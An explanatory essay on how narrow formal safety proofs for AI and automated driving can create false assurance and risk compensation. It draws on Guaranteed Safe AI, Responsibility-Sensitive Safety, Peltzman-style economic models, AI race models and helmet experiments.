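# Risk compensation and false assurance from safety proofs with a narrow scope

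## What a narrow safety proof says and how it can mislead

A formal safety proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system, such as a computer program or the controller of a vehicle, has a precisely stated property. Computer scientists call producing such proofs formal verification, and have done it for operating systems, compilers and aircraft controllers, usually at great expense. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing shows only how the system behaved on the inputs somebody tried. Several groups of researchers now want such proofs for AI systems because they doubt that testing alone can ever justify enough confidence in a powerful one.

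A safety proof covers every case, but only for a stated property, under stated conditions and a stated description of the world. People who hear "provably safe" may not notice these limits. They might relax their guard where the proof does not apply, take more risk because they feel protected, or pass off a narrow result as a general one. Researchers have studied similar effects for decades with seat belts, helmets and autopilots, but there is very little direct research on safety proofs.

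### The form of the guarantee

Spelled out in full, the conclusion of a safety proof is a conditional:

> If the world model is faithful, and the trusted base is correct, and conditions stay inside the operating domain, then the specification holds.

The world model is the mathematical description of the system's surroundings that the proof uses in place of the real ones. The trusted base is everything that is assumed correct without proof, typically the proof checker, the software that runs the system, and the hardware they run on. The operating domain is the set of conditions (places, inputs, users, speeds, hardware) under which the guarantee holds, and the specification is the precise statement of the property being proved. A proof with these four parts is called a domain-restricted proof.

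A safety proof shows that its conclusion follows from its conditions. People have to use other means, such as measurement, testing and inspection, to establish that the conditions hold. If a condition fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the certificate looks the same as before.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a prominent position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending such proofs to AI. It argues against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and users still got round its precautions within a day. The paper calls for an AI system to come with three components instead. A world model describes what would happen if the AI produced any given output. A safety specification describes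 which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least an upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

The guarantee depends mostly on that last phrase, as the paper acknowledges with a small calculation of the effect of model error. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps of operation, and the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Then the proof justifies believing that the system will meet its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9 per cent if the error rate is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand, even though the proof is flawless in both cases.

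Specifications also have limits. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from no specification (level 0), through hand-written rules for limited properties (level 3), to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context (level 7). The applications they consider readily achievable are narrow, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

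People are the hardest part of the world to model. According to the paper, nobody is likely to be able to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. It suggests instead specifying a set of things each person might do, without claiming which are likely, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This works if the set is small enough. If the set includes everything a person could conceivably do, almost any action by the AI might end in harm, so almost none could be proved safe.

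For this reason, some of the plan's supporters would confine it to domains where nobody needs to model individual people. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out. Ammann also does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. A commenter under the essay asked how anyone would bound human psychology at all. Critics go further than Ammann and say that the whole proposal promises too much.

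The essay also shows how much the wording of a specification can matter. Ammann suggests that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect a human without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. That may be enough to show that the virus cannot enter a human cell, but a virus of wheat or cattle could also pass the check, and in conversation people can easily start calling such a virus "harmless".

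Ammann now directs a £59 million programme of this kind at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its scope has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, described a move away from focusing only on controlling physical systems, and named a formally verified firewall as a likely first demonstration. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason and did not mention difficulty modelling people.

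In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann hopes for AI that people can trust in domains where a human must now oversee every step. A proof is therefore partly meant to reduce human checking, which may be reasonable inside the operating domain. Complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system because people believe it is reliable, becomes dangerous when it extends to areas the proof does not cover. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proofs multiply, and wants people to audit those with particular care.

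### A worked example: the safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical rules for automated driving developed at the company Mobileye. They acknowledge that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. They therefore require only that the car never *cause* a crash, which is narrower than what many passengers would take "safe" to mean.

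The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. The rear car has to avoid hitting the front car, whatever the driver in front does. Predicting that driver would need a model of human behaviour, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put a bound in its place: the front car will not brake harder than a fixed rate, and will not reverse. Why it brakes makes no difference. The smallest safe gap is then

$$d = v_r p + \frac{a p^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + p a)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

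(or zero, if the formula gives a negative number), where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and the front car;
- $p$ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake;
- $a$ is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that delay;
- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will apply once it has responded;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the front car will apply.

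The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, in the worst case where it is still speeding up. The third is the distance it then needs to stop. The last is the front car's stopping distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $p$ = 0.5 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 5 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², then $d$ = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 m.

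The rest of the proof is an induction over time. Whenever the gap falls below $d$, the rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way moves from one safe moment to the next without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, proving it safe and optimal for movement along the lane.

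The numbers that go into it are another matter. Here is what happens when a single assumption is wrong and the rear car is following at the supposedly safe 55.1 m:

| What differs from the assumptions | Gap actually needed | Speed of impact from 55.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.1 m | No collision |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 66.4 m | 38 km/h |
| Rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 79.1 m | 50 km/h |
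| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 99.9 m | 76 km/h |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 119.2 m | 71 km/h |

The impact speeds assume the same worst case as the formula, in which the rear car accelerates until it responds. A wet road or worn tyres could explain the weaker braking, and a human driver could explain the slower response. Half a second is a plausible response time for a computer, but the guarantee was never valid for human drivers, so it doesn't cover a person who sees automated cars following at 55 m and copies them.

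None of these crashes would contradict the theorem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking would remove this dependence, but they explain that the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that means a gap of 111.4 m, and they say it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow.

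Suppose that cars on some road used to keep 90 m apart, about three seconds, out of habit and a general feeling that it was sensible. Then someone proves that 55.1 m is enough. Under the assumptions of the proof, the other 34.9 m is waste, and closing up puts more cars on the same road. The rule requires braking only once the gap has fallen below the minimum, and its inventors wanted "agile" driving that does not hold up traffic, so a designer has a strong incentive to set the cruising gap at the minimum or just above it. But the extra 34.9 m also protected against errors in the model, though nobody had written that down. The proof took the model as given, so it could not account for this protection. For example, a car that can brake at only 4 m/s² stops in time if it starts 90 m behind, but at 55.1 m it hits the car in front at 50 km/h.

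This argument is reasoning about incentives. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer no data on whether drivers or designers treat the minimum as a target, and their rules allow a manufacturer to add a buffer. The proof could also make driving safer. A driver who habitually follows at 30 m, one second behind, would be much safer at the proved distance. Whether such a proof raises or lowers the number of crashes depends on how people drove before it and how often its assumptions fail.

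### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction can settle how an algorithm behaves because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer, he argued, is part of the physical world, and knowledge of the physical world rests on experience and is never certain. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

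Ten researchers called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous in a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They protested that nobody in verification had ever promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. In a reply printed below the letter, Fetzer said that prominent computer scientists had promised something very like it. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

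One of the scientists Fetzer had in mind was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" could in principle be found from its text by pure deduction. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), by the logician Barwise, quoted the sentence without those four words and without an ellipsis. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out the omission, and Barwise replied that earlier drafts had had the ellipsis. The slip was innocent, but it removed the condition from Hoare's claim in an article about precisely this question.

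Barwise's answer to Fetzer is still a good one. He argued that program verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and they are informative about the world to the extent that the model fits it, which usually can't be proved. The same is true whenever engineers use mathematics, yet they still form well-justified beliefs about satellites. The mistake to avoid is what Barwise called the Fallacy of Identification, which is forgetting that the model and the thing it models are different. Models of computers are better than most because people built computers and understand them, but models of a computer's users and surroundings are far worse. Barwise traced many bugs to situations or uses that the designers hadn't anticipated.

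Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that the objection applies only to someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known correctness proofs, evidently do not think so. They still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's timing, and whether the interface they verified is the one they meant to build.

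Fetzer seems to have been right about the logic, but the conditional guarantee is still worth having. In the driving example, engineers no longer need to search millions of simulated journeys for an odd sequence of manoeuvres that defeats the following rule, and can spend that effort measuring how brakes perform on wet roads. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly defend their plan by arguing that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions visible to others. Both benefits depend on someone examining the assumptions.

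### Belief, behaviour and publicity

Fetzer warned about a false belief, but a sound proof can also lead to harm when no one believes anything false, so it helps to distinguish three problems.

False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that exceeds what the evidence supports. For example, a car owner might mistakenly think the 55.1 m figure holds in heavy rain. Even if the belief doesn't change how the owner drives, it could cause harm later, such as when the owner votes on a traffic rule or buys a fleet of vans.

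Risk compensation, also called the Peltzman effect, is a change towards riskier behaviour because a safety measure has lowered the risk people perceive. It can happen without any error. For example, a driver who understands the formula, checks that the road is dry, and shortens the gap to the car ahead from 90 m to 55.1 m to get home sooner has compensated with correct beliefs, and may be happy with the trade-off. Researchers measure the result as an offset, the share of a measure's expected benefit lost because people changed their behaviour. If a measure should have prevented 100 injuries but prevents 70 because people became less careful, the offset is 30 per cent. A spillover is extra risk in an activity the measure does not protect, such as when the same driver also takes bends faster.

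Other people can compensate too, and the guarantee itself may then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might drive more aggressively around automated cars once they get used to them, which would invalidate the safety record from earlier test miles. Their example concerns test results, but it applies equally to a proof whose world model describes how people behaved before the system arrived.

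Safety-washing is choosing to present safety work in a way that makes a product or organisation seem safer than the work shows. A manufacturer is safety-washing if it advertises a "mathematically proven safe" car while its engineers know that the proof covers only following another vehicle in a lane, even if the claim misleads no buyers.

One problem can lead to another, as when an advertisement creates a belief that changes how people drive, but the problems need different remedies. A clearer label might correct the owner's mistake about rain, though it wouldn't stop a well-informed driver from deliberately following more closely. A company that profits from vagueness is also unlikely to write a clearer label unless it is forced to.

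They also call for different evidence, and most of what exists is evidence by analogy. Hardly anyone has given people a formal safety proof and watched what they did next. The closest evidence concerns protective equipment, driver assistance, verified software and other kinds of written guarantee, each of which differs from a proof about an AI system in ways that could matter. A cyclist can feel a helmet, but few people will ever read a proof, and the rest will rely on someone else's description of it. A proof's limits can be stated far more exactly than a helmet's, which might make overconfidence rarer if anyone passes those limits on. With a helmet, the person who relaxes is the wearer, but with a proof it could be the engineer who cancels a round of tests or the official who waives an inspection, and that would be hard to find in accident statistics.

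## Economic models: when a local safety gain raises total risk

A driver who shortens their following distance from 90 m to 55.1 m because a proof allows it is trading safety for time. Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago modelled that trade in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which was about seat belts and the other safety devices that American law had begun to require in cars. More recent models apply similar reasoning to companies that develop AI. A model can't show how people will react to a safety proof, but it can show how large a reaction would have to be to do more harm than the proof did good.

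### Peltzman's driver

Engineers estimated how many lives a safety device would save by assuming that people would go on driving exactly as before. Peltzman treated driving as a choice instead. Drivers want what he called "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and so on), and they can get more of it only by giving up some safety. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, turns this into an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that

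$$y = S x$$

where $x$ is the probability of an accident, $y$ is driving intensity and $S$ stands for the car's safety features. Extra intensity costs extra risk, and a safer car lowers the price. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and so tries to make $(1-x)\,y$ as large as possible.

1. In an ordinary car, with $S = 1$, the driver does best with a risk of 50 per cent and an intensity of 0.5. (The chapter uses absurdly high accident rates to make its graphs easier to read.)
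2. A new device doubles $S$ to 2. An engineer who assumes that intensity will stay at 0.5 predicts that the risk will fall to 25 per cent.
3. Intensity now costs half as much risk as it did, so the driver buys more of it. The best choice is an intensity of 1.0, which puts the risk back at 50 per cent.

The driver uses the whole safety gain to go faster, so the offset is 100 per cent. Two effects cancel out. A given increase in driving intensity now adds less risk, which tempts the driver to accept more risk in exchange for more intensity. But the driver is also better off overall, as if after a pay rise, and uses part of that gain to be safer.

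The exact cancellation comes from the formula for the driver's preferences. Substituting $y = Sx$ into $(1-x)\,y$ gives $S\,x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = 0.5$ whatever the value of $S$, so no safety device could help this driver live longer. A second driver starts from the same point but soon loses interest in extra speed, and maximises $-1/y - 4x$. When $S$ doubles, this driver settles on a risk of about 35 per cent, an offset of 41 per cent. A driver who values extra speed more than the first could end up at more than 50 per cent. LibreTexts concedes that we can't tell from theory alone which of these preferences real drivers have.

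A seat belt does not actually prevent crashes. It makes them less harmful, and Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, accordingly described regulation as lowering the real cost of an accident. Drivers who pay less for each crash may put up with more crashes, and a pedestrian then faces the extra crashes without the benefit of a belt. (Peltzman thought the American figures fitted this pattern, and other researchers dispute that.)

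So far the driver has known the true value of $S$, but the same model can also show the effect of false assurance. Suppose a proof doubles $S$ on motorways but leaves it at 1 on side streets, and the driver doesn't notice the boundary and chooses an intensity of 1.0 everywhere. The risk is 50 per cent on the motorway, as intended, but 100 per cent on the side streets. A driver who knew where the proof stopped would have reduced the intensity to 0.5 at the motorway exit.

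### Evans's feedback parameter

An offset records only what people give back, but a safety measure can also make them more careful. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, proposed a formula that allows for both:

$$\text{actual change in safety} = (1 + f) \times \text{change expected by engineers}$$

The engineers calculate their figure by assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. The feedback parameter $f$ measures how wrong that assumption is. When $f$ is negative, the offset is $-f$.

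| Value of $f$ | What people do | Injuries prevented, if engineers expected 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Become more careful | 110 |
| 0 | Carry on as before | 100 |
| −0.3 | Give back part of the gain | 70 |
| −1 | Give back all of it | 0 |
| −1.5 | Give back more than they gained | −50 (50 extra injuries) |

Evans put $f$ very close to zero for steel beams inside car doors, because most drivers don't know the beams are there. In an experiment by Evans and Robert Herman, drivers waited at a junction and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps, which makes $f$ about −0.74. As an example of a value below −1, Evans cited a study by Herms in which cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at painted crossings as at unpainted ones, relative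 to the number of people crossing.

Evans objected to the phrase "risk compensation" because it names a cause, when all anyone has observed is a difference between the expected and actual results. The same caution applies to safety proofs. If accidents don't fall after a company installs a verified controller, its drivers may have become careless, or the proof's world model may have been wrong from the start.

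Like the beam in the door, a verified component deep in a car's software can't change the behavior of drivers who have never heard of it, although its engineers might still react to it. Drivers may also react if the proof is advertised. But $f$ is a single number for the whole system, so we can't tell from it whether people took the extra risk inside the operating domain, where the proof still protects them, or outside it.

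### Risk inside and outside the operating domain

To separate the two, split total risk into a part that the proof covers and a part that it doesn't:

$$R = E_p h_p + E_o h_o$$

Here $E$ is exposure (such as hours of use or miles driven), $h$ is the hazard per unit of exposure, and the subscripts stand for the proved domain and everything outside it. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

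Suppose total risk is 100 units, 10 of them in the proved domain. The proof removes 90 per cent of the hazard there, but because the system is now safer, people use it 50 per cent more in that domain. The risk there falls to 10 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.5 units, a saving of 8.5. A rise of about 9.4 per cent in the 90 units of risk outside the proof would cancel that saving. If the proved domain had carried 50 of the 100 units, the same proof would have saved 42.5, and risk elsewhere would have to rise by 85 per cent to cancel the saving.

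| Share of risk the proof covers | Units saved | Rise elsewhere that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.4% |
| 25% | 21.3 | 28% |
| 50% | 42.5 | 85% |
| 80% | 68 | 340% |

The smaller the share of total risk that a proof covers, the less spillover is needed to cancel its benefit. In the 10-unit case, engineers would have expected the proof to save 9 units. A 9.4 per cent spillover cancels that saving, making Evans's $f$ equal to −1. A 15 per cent spillover lowers $f$ to about −1.6 and raises total risk from 100 to 105.

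Growth in use inside the proved domain is much less of a worry. With nine-tenths of the hazard gone, people would have to use the system ten times as much to bring the risk there back to its old level. Some growth is still likely. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI under the threat of cyberattack, and finds that a firm with better controls benefits from using AI more widely, even when it misperceives nothing.

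The effect on total risk depends on where the new use comes from. If people move existing activity into the proved domain, risk elsewhere falls. Suppose every unit of exposure was equally hazardous at the start, and all the extra use in the 10-unit case came from the unproved part. The unproved part then shrinks from 90 units to 85, and the saving grows from 8.5 to 13.5. But new use can also add unproved activity. A car with a guarantee for motorways may encourage trips that nobody would otherwise have made, all of which begin and end on ordinary streets. These trips could raise risk elsewhere by 9.4 per cent even if nobody drove less carefully.

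The table rests on an unstated assumption that a narrow proof can relax people as much as a broad one. If a proof that covered 10 per cent of the risk reassured people only a fifth as much as one that covered 50 per cent, most of the difference between the two would disappear. People who judge a proof by its actual scope would probably react roughly this way, but those who hear only "provably safe" can't adjust their reaction to the scope, and for them the table is a reasonable guide. Laboratory researchers have looked for spillovers of this kind from protective equipment, with mixed results.

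### Competition between developers

Unlike Peltzman's driver, AI companies are competing with one another. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive model, built by the group Modeling Cooperation, in which each company can make its system more capable by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of capability safer, but the companies respond by pushing capability further to avoid losing to one another, which can use up the entire safety gain.

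A safety improvement is most certain to reduce risk when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies already build the most capable systems they can, so they can't respond by pushing capability further, and any improvement in safety reduces risk. Companies that had been holding back can speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to make them safer overall. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a breakthrough would raise total risk, because the model produces that result only under restrictive assumptions about how safety scales and how companies win.

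Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at what happens when developers' inputs get cheaper. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. Every developer might cause a disaster, which would cost all of them. The production functions are

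$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power spent on performance and on safety, $p$ is performance, and $s$ is the odds that the developer does *not* cause a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure productivity, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well each kind of work scales with computing power. The important parameter is $\theta$, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

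When the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, and raises it if $\theta$ is smaller. For example, let $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 2$, and suppose a developer gets four times as much computing power and divides it as before. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by four, so the odds halve. A 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster becomes an 18 per cent chance. The developer could prevent this by moving more of its budget to safety, but in the race it doesn't move enough.

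A small subsidy to only one developer can lower safety, partly because a rival that falls behind cuts corners to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put the rivals out of contention can bring the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because the favoured developer can then concentrate on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the claim about rivals, as participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

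The weakest premise is the value of $\theta$, because nobody knows it and the direction of the main result depends on it. Jensen and colleagues cite work in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, which gives some reason to hope for the benign case. They also fix the size of the prize, so extra capability helps a developer win but is worth nothing in itself. The model was too complicated for general proofs, so they checked their claims by solving it at many sets of parameter values.

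A safety proof that only makes safety work more productive raises $A$, so the result about the price of computing power doesn't apply. That result would apply more directly to a proof that let a developer stop paying people to oversee a system, because the developer could spend the savings on anything, including performance.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. If the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back, because a firm that stays level with the threshold can grow as fast as the threshold rises and so gives up less growth. The firms still turn every advance in safety into capability, as Peltzman's driver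 does, but they can do so without going above the safe level. When the risk of disaster is low enough, however, the firms may still race, even if safety advances almost as fast as they can advance their capabilities.

The threshold in this model measures real safety, which both firms can see. If they mistook a narrow proof for a general one, their estimate of the threshold would rise but the threshold itself would not. Firms that carefully kept to this estimate would then run a risk they thought they had avoided.

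### A weak rule for the last firm in the chain

Safety work on an AI product usually involves more than one company, and a requirement on one of them can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist firm that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The generalist invests in safety first, and the specialist adds to it. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both.

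Their main example sets every cost and revenue coefficient to 1 and requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The table applies their formulas to two firms that split the revenue evenly.

| Rule | Safety after the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
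| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the generalist does, so the generalist has to invest if it wants to sell a safer product. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety ends up slightly lower than with no rule at all, and with a minimum of 0.38 it ends up almost a quarter lower.

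Rules for both firms work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. The firms need binding rules to reach this result, because under an informal agreement the specialist, which moves last, would gain by investing less than it had promised.

The generalist in this model cuts its safety work because it correctly expects somebody else to do it, so the result doesn't depend on anyone being overconfident. Something similar could happen if regulators required the company that sells the final product to prove some modest property but required nothing of the company that trained the underlying model.

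It is less clear how often a weak rule *would* backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs and shared revenue, there is always some weak rule for the specialist that backfires. Their theorem covers a single specialist and treats safety as one quantity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing downstream firms that bargain with the provider over its fees, and finds no backfiring. It takes the costs of accidents from research on how AI systems improve with more data. In that model, minimum safety levels raise safety investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' stylised quadratic costs and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. If so, whether their result applies to a real industry depends on the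 shape of its cost curve and the structure of its market.

### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

Three philosophers have gone further and argued that safety measures for AI may be dangerous in general. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. They think AI may be in the same position, and set out four premises:

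1. A safety failure will occur. (They count as a failure an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments and locking the front door, because neither makes the next accident worse. They present the argument as a puzzle for people who reject its conclusion, and consider three ways to resolve it.

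A constant yearly chance of failure makes failure inevitable eventually, but optimists argue that a shrinking one need not. If the chance is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the probability of ever failing is only about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sooner or later exceed safety for a while.

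These reasons to expect failure fall well short of the near certainty that the argument needs. A measure that makes the first failure ten times worse is still worth having if it has a better than 90 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether. If it makes the failure only twice as bad, that chance must exceed 50 per cent. The premise that failure is certain is the weakest of the four because it avoids this calculation by setting the chance of prevention to zero. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the damage from advanced AI may have no upper limit, in which case no achievable chance of prevention would be enough.

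Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They allow that fixed handles on the rock face could be a good idea, since a climber can grab them on the way down. The last group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. If a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be on the larger town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but doubt that anyone can be so sure of what AI will do later. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *AI Safety* objected more simply that many people who worry about AI want to pause its development, a safety measure that stops the climb.

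Safety proofs can resemble either the chalk or the handles. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens limits what an AI system could do with it, however powerful the AI becomes, and so counts against the second premise. A proof that persuades a company to run a more powerful system with fewer people watching is more like the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention that this could happen through funding, because AI that seems safe attracts more of it and dangerous systems then arrive sooner. Since the funding depends on how safe AI *seems*, a narrow proof would have the same effect if investors mistook it for a general one.

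### Who bears the extra risk

The driver who knowingly shortens the gap to 55.1 m may be better off. The economist Walter Oi remarks in *Safety at Any Price* that almost nobody risks injury for the sheer joy of it; people want something in return. In the textbook version of Peltzman's model, the driver's satisfaction, $(1-x)\,y$, is 0.25 in the ordinary car. With the new device, it rises to 0.375 if the driver takes the whole benefit as safety, and to 0.5 if the driver goes faster instead. In the second case, accident statistics would show no benefit from the device, although the driver is twice as well off as before.

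This defence works only if the person who gains from the extra risk also bears it. Suppose the device protects people inside the car, and the danger to a pedestrian depends only on how intensively people drive. Driving intensity has doubled, so the pedestrian is in twice as much danger and gets nothing in return. Even careful drivers impose costs on each other. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2005), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated that a typical additional driver in California raised other drivers' insurance costs by between $1,725 and $3,239 a year.

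AI developers impose risks on a much larger scale. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger that their speed creates. In the main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they followed a common speed limit set only to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1 per cent. If each laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could go as fast as it liked, the probability would be 53.6 per cent. Safety work in this model reduces the risk but leaves most of it, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

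Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a published scenario and doesn't offer it as an estimate. The results change a good deal with other inputs, as they do in all models of this kind. Peltzman, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), said that critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response but dispute its size in particular cases. No choice of utility or production function can settle that dispute. Settling it for a safety proof would require measuring what share of total risk the proof covers, how much more people use the system because of it, and how much more risk they take elsewhere.

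## Controlled experiments: protection, risk-taking and reliance on machines

Whether a narrow proof does more harm than good depends partly on how much extra risk people take where the proof doesn't apply. Accident records rarely separate this extra risk from the effects of other changes at the same time, but experimenters can isolate it by randomly assigning protection and comparing how the two groups behave. Psychologists have done this with helmets and automatic warning systems, and a few recent studies have used formal verification.

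### A helmet at a computer

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether wearing a helmet affects risk-taking in a task where the helmet offers no protection. They told 80 people that a head-mounted device would track their eyes while they did some computer tasks. The device was a dummy, mounted on a bicycle helmet for about half of the participants and on a baseball cap for the rest. The experimenters described the headgear as a mount for the eye tracker and did not mention safety.

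One task was a game with 30 balloons. Each button press inflated the balloon a little and added imaginary money. The player could stop and bank the money at any time, but lost the money from that round if the balloon burst, which happened at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. The risk score was the average number of presses on balloons that did not burst.

People in helmets averaged 40.4 presses and people in caps 31.1, a gap of 0.59 standard deviations ($d$ = 0.59). The helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and novelty (23.2 against 18.8 out of 40). Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet had made people think of safety without noticing, which made them more willing to take risks of any kind. Under an older rule in the field, people don't compensate for protection they are unaware of, such as the steel beams inside a car door. If Gamble and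 Walker are right, this rule is wrong, and a proof could make people bolder in unrelated matters just by bringing safety to mind.

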